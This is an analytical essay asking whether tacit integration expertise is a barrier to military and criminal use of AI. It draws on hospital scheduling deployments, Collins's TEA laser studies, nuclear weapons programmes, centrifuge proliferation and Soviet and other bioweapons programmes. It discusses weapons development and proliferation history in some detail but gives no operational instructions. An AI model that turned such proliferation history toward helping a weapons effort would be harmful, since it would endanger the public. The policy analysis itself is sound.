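# Integration expertise as a barrier to military and criminal use of AI

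## What integration expertise is, and when it would be a chokepoint

Integration expertise is the skill of turning a general AI model into a system that works reliably in a particular setting. Developers train a general model for many tasks, not for any one weapon, crime or business. Anyone with a subscription can use one, and anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it unsupervised. To make either kind part of a weapon or a criminal operation, someone has to fit it to data, hardware, procedures and people, and much of that skill comes from practice. A shortage of skilled people may therefore be holding back armed forces, weapons developers and criminals who already have the models they want. The shortage may also barely matter, or AI may be removing it. The concepts for judging between these possibilities are older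 than today's AI, and many come from the study of how scientists copy one another's experiments.

### From a model to a working system

Suppose a hospital wants a computer to draw up its operating-room schedule. A general model can write a plausible schedule from a pasted list of operations and nurses, but the hospital cannot use the model yet. Someone has to connect it to the hospital's records so that it receives each day's surgical requests and staff absences. Someone also has to learn the schedulers' unwritten rules, test the output on ordinary days and bad ones, teach the staff when to overrule it, and keep updating the system as surgeons come and go.

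*Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at a hospital in Yinchuan, China, where staff spent about seven hours a day assigning some 50 operating rooms and 130 nurses by hand. The developers interviewed six surgeons, ten nurses and four managers, then had six people with at least fifteen years' experience settle the rules. They built the program into the hospital's existing information system, tested it for two weeks and fixed the problems users reported. Scheduling time fell to two hours a day, and the share of operations with a nurse from the right specialty rose from 79% to 94%. The comparison is between two halves of one year in one hospital, so other changes may have contributed. Schedulers spend the remaining two hours checking assignments, adjusting difficult cases and fitting in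 emergencies. The schedule does not include anaesthetists, because their staffing system does not connect to the hospital's.

That program applies fixed rules and contains no AI. Its makers still had to do most of the work listed above, and a more capable model would not have brought in the anaesthetists for them.

Writing on hospital AI also mostly suggests that an accurate model is not enough for a successful deployment. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that early adopters keep finding that model accuracy is rarely the obstacle. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* adds that better forecasts of operation length do not automatically produce better schedules, and that a forecast may be less accurate in another hospital. *Dynamic Physician Rostering in Emergency Departments* lists patchy records, older scheduling software, and staff who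 may resist less predictable hours as obstacles to using a model that assigns emergency doctors to shifts. Specialists interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describe AI agents that fail because they do not fit the way clinicians work, though the specialists count scheduling among the successes.

A small setting needs much less integration expertise. *Artificial Intelligence for Hospital Scheduling* describes a single department that built its scheduler from ChatGPT and an Excel spreadsheet, which cut the job from about four hours to two by a rough first estimate. The gap between a model and a working system grows with the number of other systems and people the tool has to work with. This is one reason to expect that a lack of integration expertise would limit an air force more than a lone fraudster.

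### Knowledge that people cannot write down

If part of integration expertise cannot be put into words, neither a manual nor a model trained on every manual can fully supply it. The idea that some skills are like this goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists balance through muscular adjustments that they could not list, and they fall off if they try to attend to each one. The same is true of intellectual skills. A medical student can get the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but cannot use the list before learning to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher. The teacher can give instructions, but the pupil has to work out how to act on them, and in doing so discovers what the teacher was unable to say.

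Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and that a reader who has never met the author can use. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people and teams gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Polanyi thought the line between them could move. A motion study, for example, can put part of a skill into words, though the learner must still combine the parts. He also thought that explicit knowledge always has tacit roots, as Gulick summarises his view in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*. For AI, this means that instructions from a model, however good, are text that a reader has to understand and carry out.

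### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins found an unusually clear case for testing how much this matters in practice. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

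In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser running, or had taken in someone who had worked there. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving between laboratories for an extended period. Collins also heard of two cases in which people tried and failed to learn the technique from a colleague who had all the details but had never built the laser.

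Part of the explanation is that authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article gives "enough to show that you've done it, but never enough to enable anyone else". But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One heavy component had to sit close to the top of the laser, because the laser would not work with a long connecting wire. People working from the circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, while those who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held it in place, often without knowing what the frame was for. Builders could also overestimate a detail's importance. One laboratory thought it had to machine the electrodes very precisely and found the job impossible, while a second filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated the avoidable loss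 at perhaps six months and £2,000.

The study covers a dozen laboratories, and Collins says he chose a field that suited the thesis because it was new, so nobody had learned the know-how as a student, and because the know-how was embodied in visible objects. He also does not claim that building from papers was impossible. A French and a British laboratory came within six months of the Canadians on a more advanced design, apparently by their own route. The know-how did spread. Eighteen months after the announcement, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to, and some months later a commercial version was on sale.

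### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and what a model could supply

Collins later concluded that this early work had conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates by why the knowledge stays unwritten. Most jobs involve all three. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, at least a bit at a time, but isn't, because someone is keeping a secret or the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. A lot of what the laser builders knew was of this sort. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can in principle describe it, but a reader of the description still has to practise. Collective tacit knowledge is the judgement that people acquire by belonging to a group. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still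 be acceptable. Collins sees no foreseeable way to spell that judgement out.

A model trained on text could most plausibly supply the relational kind, if somebody has written it down. The detail about the laser's connecting wire was not in print in 1971, but it is now, so a model can pass it on. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that this lag is permanent, because people at the front of any field keep producing new relational knowledge and share it first in conversation. With bodily skill, a model can describe the technique and comment on a photograph of the result, but it cannot practise for the user. A machine may, however, get the same result without manual skill.

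Collins and Thorne discuss collective knowledge by revisiting an episode in which gravitational-wave physicists set aside a competently written paper by a physics professor. The physicists did so because the author was unfamiliar, the journal was odd, and they associated the style with cranks. They had learned to judge papers this way over years among other physicists, and hardly any of what they learned was written down. The argument depends on models lacking access to such knowledge, which could change. Collins and Thorne concede in the same paper that models might come across similar criteria in written sources, and that a model able to follow speech could one day sit in on an expert group.

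There is also evidence that a model can extract know-how that experts have not managed to put into words. Codification, which means turning tacit knowledge into instructions, software or equipment that others can use, has usually relied on experts explaining themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) instead asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, to extract how expert tutors think from 320 short exchanges. In each exchange, a pupil makes a mistake in mathematics, and a novice tutor and an expert each reply. People who had never tutored mathematics then received the model's steps, a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors, or no guidance. On a ten-point scale, the novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those given the interview-based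 method scored 0.43 below, and those given the model's steps scored 0.09 above. The margins of error are wide, but the difference between the two kinds of guidance is statistically significant.

I would not stretch that result far.

The replies were more caring than those based on the experts' own account, but the two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in usefulness. A language model also did the scoring. Most importantly, the task took place entirely in text, so the record held everything the expert did, whereas a repair crew or a planning staff leaves a much less complete record.

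### Four tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input that an activity cannot do without and that some party can withhold. For integration expertise to be one, four things have to be true:

- The skill is necessary, so that people who lack it fail even with the model, the money and the equipment.
- It is scarce, so that those who want it cannot easily find someone who has it.
- It has no ready substitute, such as a product that does the same job.
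- Someone can withhold it, and the refusal holds.

The laser know-how met these conditions only for a while. Contact with a working laboratory was close to necessary at first. It was also scarce, but every laboratory that succeeded could teach the next. Two Canadian firms then provided a substitute by manufacturing the laser. Collins found that laboratories often withheld know-how politely, by showing visitors only part of the apparatus or by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. The know-how spread anyway, because one well-resourced British defence laboratory felt secure enough to help the others.

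The need for a skill can therefore hold people back without giving anyone a means of control. The fourth test is the hardest for a government that hopes to use the barrier, because engineers who leave a job take their skills with them.

"Barrier" can also mean several different things. It can be a wall that stops everyone permanently, or a delay, which matters according to its length. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists succeeded only in 1999 in repeating a measurement on sapphire crystals that Russians had made some twenty years earlier, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. With the laser, the delay was more like months. A barrier can also be a filter that stops weak actors but not strong ones. Who gets through depends largely on absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, take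 in and apply knowledge from outside. For example, the number of visits a laser laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Finally, a barrier can be a cost, which stops nobody who is willing to pay it. The same skill can be a cost to a defence ministry and a filter to a small gang, so we can infer little about one from a finding about the other.

### Five ways past the barrier

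An actor who lacks the skill can learn it, hire someone who has it, buy it packaged, codify it or use what others have codified, or have AI do the work. The laser laboratories used most of these methods, including learning through visits and failed attempts and taking in people from laboratories that had succeeded. Hiring is quicker than learning, but a recruit brings only what one person knows.

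Packaging means selling expertise as a finished tool or service, so the buyer doesn't need to have it. One British laboratory, for example, bought a laser after failing to build one itself. The expertise stays with the seller, who can in principle refuse the next customer, so packaging can remove a barrier for buyers while creating a new chokepoint. Once codified instructions are public, no seller can withhold them, but they are seldom complete. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool, yet an American university group trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

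A newer option is to have AI do the integration work. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* describes senior trainee doctors who used an AI coding tool and ChatGPT to build scheduling software for their own hospital programme. They said it saved time, though nobody measured how much. The AI did much of the programming, while the doctors specified the shifts, leave and cover that the schedule had to respect and checked the results by hand. It is an open question whether AI can also work out what to ask for and notice wrong answers for someone planning a weapon or a fraud.

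### Three positions

One view is that the barrier will last. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* treats a model's advice as additional explicit knowledge, which a novice cannot check and which does not replace what a team learns by working together. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi considered tacit knowledge similarly important in developing nuclear weapons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, for reasons that better models do not remove. If this view is right, beginners with AI should keep failing to carry out practical tasks from start to finish even as models improve, and organisations that lose their expert suppliers should struggle to replace them.

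Others accept that the barrier is real but expect it to weaken over time. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, calls it a real obstacle today for anyone working without a mentor, but expects automated laboratories to take over a growing share of the skill that only people have now. The tutoring experiment and the trainee doctors' scheduler both fit this view. If it is right, the same test repeated with newer models should show a shrinking need for a skilled person, so a failure recorded in 2024 is weak evidence about 2027.

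The remaining possibility is that people always overrated the barrier. The biologist Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that, for biological weapons, much of the knowledge others call tacit can be put into words. Collins's remark that a lot of the laser builders' knowledge was relational gives them some support, since people can pass on in one frank conversation what they had kept secret or not thought to mention. If the barrier was overrated, past programmes failed mainly for other reasons, such as bad management, secrecy or a lack of serious effort. Cases from before AI in which determined outsiders managed without the experts would be evidence for this view.

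## Historical case studies: nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a useful test case because the basic information has long been public. The US government published a general account of its wartime bomb project in 1945, and open work in physics and engineering has since supplied much of the missing detail. A state that has this information and still fails to build a bomb must lack something else. That could be fissile material (the specially prepared uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs), money, competent managers, or the tacit knowledge of people who have built a bomb before.

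The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the fullest case for tacit knowledge in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted as a chapter of *Knowing Machines*. They drew on the history of the wartime laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and how the bomb spread to other countries.

### What the weapons designers said

The physicists who set up Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, expected an easy job. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in 1942 that about six people could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from extra work the laboratory had taken on in processing materials, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute most of it to practical engineering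 that the physicists had thought would be simple.

This doesn't prove that the missing knowledge was tacit. The physicists may only have lacked explicit knowledge that was already in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests that the knowledge was tacit, but they admit that the historians who compiled it were not asking this question.

Between 1989 and 1991 two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, almost all of them American, about unclassified matters. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and some of the fastest machines in the world, but they said they could not rely on calculation alone. They would not use a new program until it reproduced the results of past tests, and they called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came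 within 25% of it. They also relied on "judgment", a feel for when to trust the program and for which small changes mattered. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but could not.

Designers acquired judgment slowly. A new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another estimated about seventy for the late 1980s. Judgment was also partly collective. Younger designers took their results to older ones for review, and colleagues scrutinized every design at length before it went into production, so a state that hired one designer would have gained only part of the laboratory's knowledge. Production workers in the factories had their own know-how,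 because they had learned to bridge the gaps that written specifications always left.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to claim that judgment depends on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that even the computer specialists did not claim their programs were enough. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A newcomer would start with a cruder weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physics of such a weapon allows more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what it takes to keep developing advanced weapons than about what it takes to build a first one.

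### Copies that took longer than the original

If explicit knowledge were enough to build a nuclear weapon, a newcomer country with a good description of a working bomb should need much less time than the bomb's inventors did. If tacit knowledge matters, each newcomer has to build up the skill again, and may end up with something different from what it set out to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for the programmes that succeeded.

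| Programme | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Help from an earlier weapons programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy, no personal contact |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with designers |
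| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, little on the weapon itself |
| Israel | about 1957 (uncertain) | about 1968 (uncertain) | 11 | Uncertain |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet case comes closest to an experiment on how much a stolen design helps. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a diagram and a detailed description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided that copying it was the safest course. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but the project eventually took many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The information did give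 them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Under an agreement with the Americans, they had left the written records behind, so after the war some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. But each had seen only part of that work, and even when they knew what a component should be like, they still had to work out how to make it. Planners had first expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The team had intended to copy the American bomb but ended up building a different weapon, partly because it judged the American way of handling the bomb unsafe.

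This is what MacKenzie and Spinardi mean when they say that later programmes looked more like reinvention than copying.

The durations in the table are weaker evidence than the histories of the programmes. Every programme had to produce its own fissile material or find a supply, so nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The Manhattan Project is also hard to use as a benchmark, because hardly any later programme could match its money, talent and urgency. A poorer country might take longer even if it knew just as much. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that these complications rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a bomb".

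The record of first tests also counts against a strong version of their view. As far as they could establish in 1995, the first test in every country that followed the United States had worked, though North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short of its announced yield. The conspicuous early failures were in the United States. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory founded in 1952, had access to all the documents at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed, and it had no success until 1955. *The Less Apparent Component*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats this as an excellent example of competent people failing because they lacked tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying out new ideas, which often fail even when the designers are experienced. The foreign teams were more cautious, which seems to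 have made up for much of their inexperience.

Tacit knowledge may matter less after one country has succeeded. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than the Americans had.

### Three physicists and a library

According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, Livermore ran the secret "Nth Country Experiment" in the 1960s to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose three postdoctoral researchers because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

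The work ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years, far less than any programme in the table. Livermore's specialists judged that the resulting design would probably have worked. This was not an isolated result, as MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports of undergraduates at Princeton and MIT who drafted roughly feasible designs from open documents.

However, the experiment produced only a design, so the three men never had to obtain fissile material, make parts to specification, recruit a workforce or diagnose unexpected failures. They also had help that a real outsider would lack. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. This spared them most of the trial and error through which the Soviet and British teams had acquired their skill.

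The experiment therefore contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it first appears to. It is strong evidence that a credible first design was never hard to produce, at least for people with doctorates in physics. But it did not test building the weapon, which gave the Soviet and British teams most of their trouble. It also suggests that an AI model would help least with design. If three newcomers could work out a credible design from library sources sixty years ago, a state with a physics department would gain little from a model that explains those sources. A group with no physicists might gain more, but it would still have to build the weapon, with fewer people able to do the work.

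### Centrifuges and the rising level of ordinary skill

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. If missing know-how holds states back at any step, it should be this one. The physicist R. Scott Kemp, who has examined this step in the greatest detail, concludes that missing know-how mostly does not hold states back.

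*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher levels of enrichment, for bombs. It covers twenty countries and draws on formerly secret studies by the US and British governments. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, among them Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

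Building a centrifuge plant takes few people compared with the early bomb programmes. Kemp estimates, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year, for as little as $20 million at 2014 prices. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In a review of Kemp's study, Peter Jenkins counts thirteen of twenty countries that built enrichment plants without outside help.

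Kemp's explanation is that countries have become more capable, while the basic centrifuge technology has not changed since the 1960s. Machine tools have improved, engineering education has spread, and skills that were once rare have become common. Under the four tests, the skill is still necessary, but it is no longer scarce and no foreign supplier can withhold it.

How this applies to AI depends heavily on whether the required level of performance stays fixed. Kemp accepts that export controls still limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges, and Jenkins adds that controls delay a state by making it develop the machines itself and solve the problems involved. Rising general competence helps an actor that needs only an adequate system, but one that needs to match the best has to keep up as the best improves, which is closer to the position of the American designers in the interviews.

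Kemp's account only partly conflicts with MacKenzie and Spinardi's, because he wrote about making the material and they wrote about making weapons. They disagree over whether a country needs contact with people who have done the job before. The independent programmes Kemp describes suggest that a country can do without such contact if its engineers have learned similar skills elsewhere. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states found their workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. MacKenzie and Spinardi supply part of the answer by listing civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering as alternative sources of tacit knowledge. In South Africa, foreign cooperation on nuclear power raised the general competence of the engineers without directly aiding the weapons programme.

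### Bad managers and bought designs

The one barrier Kemp still sees is that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. He told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to get further because of their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* and a related article, both from 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that nuclear weapons programmes had been getting slower mainly because of how they were managed. All seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about seventeen years on average. A shortage of information does not easily explain this, because information became easier to get over the same period. Hymans blames rulers of states with weak institutions,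 who meddle in technical decisions, demand quick results for political reasons and drive out or demoralise good scientists.

Around 1970, international inspection also began, export controls grew tighter, and the states starting programmes were on the whole poorer, so ten later cases are not enough to establish that poor management did most of the harm to these programmes. Poor management is also hard to separate from a lack of tacit knowledge, because a team builds up know-how by trying things, admitting failures and staying together, and a frightened or constantly reorganised team does little of this. If Hymans is right, better technical advice from an AI model would not solve the main problem in states that manage their programmes poorly.

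Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon could be explained by a lack of tacit knowledge, poor management or outside interference, and these causes are hard to separate. Its programme began in the mid-1970s and had produced no weapon when war and inspections exposed it in 1991. It had plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce, the open literature, useful computer programs and a long list of specialised equipment bought from Western firms. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the programme as a natural experiment in whether bought technology can replace skill, and conclude that Iraq still had to develop much of the skill to use what it bought. They cite a judgment that the programme's weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel". But Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route, and suppliers' governments intercepted some of its purchases.

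Libya tried to buy a far more complete package from A. Q. Khan, who by press accounts had picked up enrichment know-how while working at Urenco, a European enrichment company, and taken it to Pakistan. Khan later ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. According to Dennis, Khan apparently promised Libya a ready-to-run system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated it, and points out that the country had already bought advanced conventional arms that nobody in its forces could use. Libya would also have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked, and Dennis suggests that Khan might have sold defective equipment to a customer unable to recognize the defects.

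Libya gave up its programme in 2003 before building a weapon, so it is unknown how far a fuller delivery would have taken it. Pakistan's experience is more informative. According to press reports that Dennis cites, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, and MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a US official who compared the blueprints to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a beginner's first attempt will succeed. Pakistan nevertheless built a bomb. Its own laboratories and established programme gave it the absorptive capacity to eventually use a design that Libya could not have used.

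### What a small and secret record can support

About ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so every argument from this history relies on the same few cases, and a single doubtful classification can change the pattern. Many explanations can also fit these cases, because the countries differ in wealth, alliances, urgency and much else besides know-how.

Secrecy makes the cases harder to interpret and can distort them in either direction. Successful tests are detected worldwide, while abandoned projects may leave little trace, which could make the barrier look weaker than it is. But outsiders also struggle to distinguish a country that chooses not to build a weapon from one that cannot. Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries with centrifuge programmes stopped short of a weapon by choice. Counting them as failures would make the barrier look stronger than it is.

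Even governments with large intelligence services have misjudged other countries' skills. Dennis believes Western agencies misread Iraq because they assumed it would start from the point other states had reached, when it was using methods from the 1940s. Sources also differ on basic figures. Dennis puts the number of fully skilled American weapons designers at fifty at the height of the Cold War, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled a peak of eighty.

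### Losing the skill and learning it again

Cases in which one organisation loses a skill and has to recover it avoid several of these problems, because the country, purpose and product stay the same. One such case is Fogbank, the codename of a classified material that the United States made for warheads in the 1980s and needed again in the 2000s to refurbish them. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made the material and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Difficulties in making Fogbank again delayed the refurbished warheads by about a year and cost $69 million.

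Poor record-keeping was only part of the problem. Los Alamos later explained that the new makers at first followed the old process and got an unsatisfactory result, because the original makers had never realised that the quality of their product depended on one feature of the process. They therefore could not have recorded its importance. The laser builders whom Collins studied had likewise copied a frame without knowing what it was for.

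Still, the agency did recover the skill, and a year and $69 million are small amounts for the American nuclear arsenal. Fogbank was also just one material, and the rest of the organisation was intact. Relearning an entire trade would be much harder. *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back in the bottle*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes the analyst Christopher Ford, who warns that a former nuclear power could find what it once knew "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

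Skill can also fade without anyone noticing. When the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, some senior designers left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled seeing colleagues "lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, a test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons, which cast doubt on many of those weapons. The laboratories have managed the much longer pause since the 1990s better than some designers feared. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how powerful simulations and experiments short of a nuclear explosion have helped the laboratories train a new generation of designers. Senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgment,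 and nobody can directly check how good that judgment is without full tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that this kind of loss could "uninvent" the bomb. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might die out with the people who had it. Anyone who wanted a bomb would then have to go through something like the original process of invention, even with the old documents in hand. They do not claim that the physics would be forgotten or that rebuilding would be impossible, and they give reasons why it might be easier than the first attempt, since people would know that it could be done and could bring skills from related industries. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials,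 institutions and governing rules.

People willing to cut corners might avoid much of the relearning. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out such people making a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did this. Their case for the value of tacit knowledge is therefore that lacking it slows a weapons programme. Dennis agrees, calling its absence a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which gives other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions. That time is useful only if somebody notices the programme. US intelligence followed the small, covert South African effort in reasonable detail, but South Africa still built its weapons.

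## Historical case studies: biological weapons

Biological weapons spread microorganisms, or toxins they produce, to cause disease. They offer a more direct test of whether expertise is a barrier than nuclear weapons do, because no starting material is as hard to obtain as fissile material. The organisms occur in nature, and hospitals and drug companies use much of the same equipment. If skill were a minor obstacle, states and groups with money and time should mostly have succeeded.

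Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an economist by training who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that bioweapons programmes mostly fell short, and that the obstacles were intangible, lying in what their staff knew and how they organised the work. She expanded the article into a book in 2014. Much of the case for a lasting barrier to biological weapons relies on the evidence she collected.

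### What the weapons scientists remembered

Between 2008 and 2012, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel interviewed scientists, technicians, managers and administrators from the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes for an oral history project. The main finding, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, was that skill in civilian biology carries over poorly to weapons work. When the Soviet Union opened a new institute in the 1970s, it recruited accomplished virologists, who still needed about five years to learn the work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. The Americans, who had started with nobody to learn from, told her it took them about two decades to know their agents well enough.

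The veterans were recalling work from decades earlier and may like to think that their craft was difficult, but they did not say so at first. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the work step by step, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or another specialist they would need. He finally conceded that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way, though always under her questioning.

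Stronger evidence comes from a Soviet attempt to move production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory received a sample and about 400 pages of documents, but its staff tried for two years without success. Scientists from the institute then joined them. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the combined team spent three more years adapting the process to the new site and produced a weapon that differed from the original. Britain's attempt to copy the American atomic bomb had also resulted in a different weapon.

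The staff at the Stepnogorsk factory were professionals with state funding, and the designers wanted the transfer to work, so neither a lack of money nor deliberate withholding explains the delay. But the factory had to produce a military weapon in quantity, and a small group that wanted far less might not need nearly as much time.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that much of the missing knowledge belonged to teams. Scientists and technicians who work together for years build up what she calls communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Mastering one organism also teaches little about the next, so a programme that gives up on its first choice largely starts again.

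If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that important weapons knowledge can be held by teams, governments can influence the barrier, and have sometimes lowered it by mistake. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay in their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy, but later concluded that in institutes where the important knowledge was communal, it kept together the teams that a revived programme would need. She would prefer to give the scientists reasons to leave the field, although there is a risk that those who leave will teach others.

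### Five programmes and what they achieved

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares four state programmes and one run by a religious cult. The sums below come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Programme | Years | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | about 60 | about $35 billion | Several working weapons, but none from two decades of work on genetically engineered agents |
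| United States | 27 | about $700 million | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | about 20 | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 | over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japanese cult) | 6 | about $10 million | No working weapon |

A programme's size did not determine its results. The Soviet programme had thousands of staff at hundreds of sites, while the Iraqi one had about a hundred people. The Soviet Union started twenty years before the United States but had achieved only about as much by the 1960s. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Most of the money and staff went into this later phase, which produced the least.

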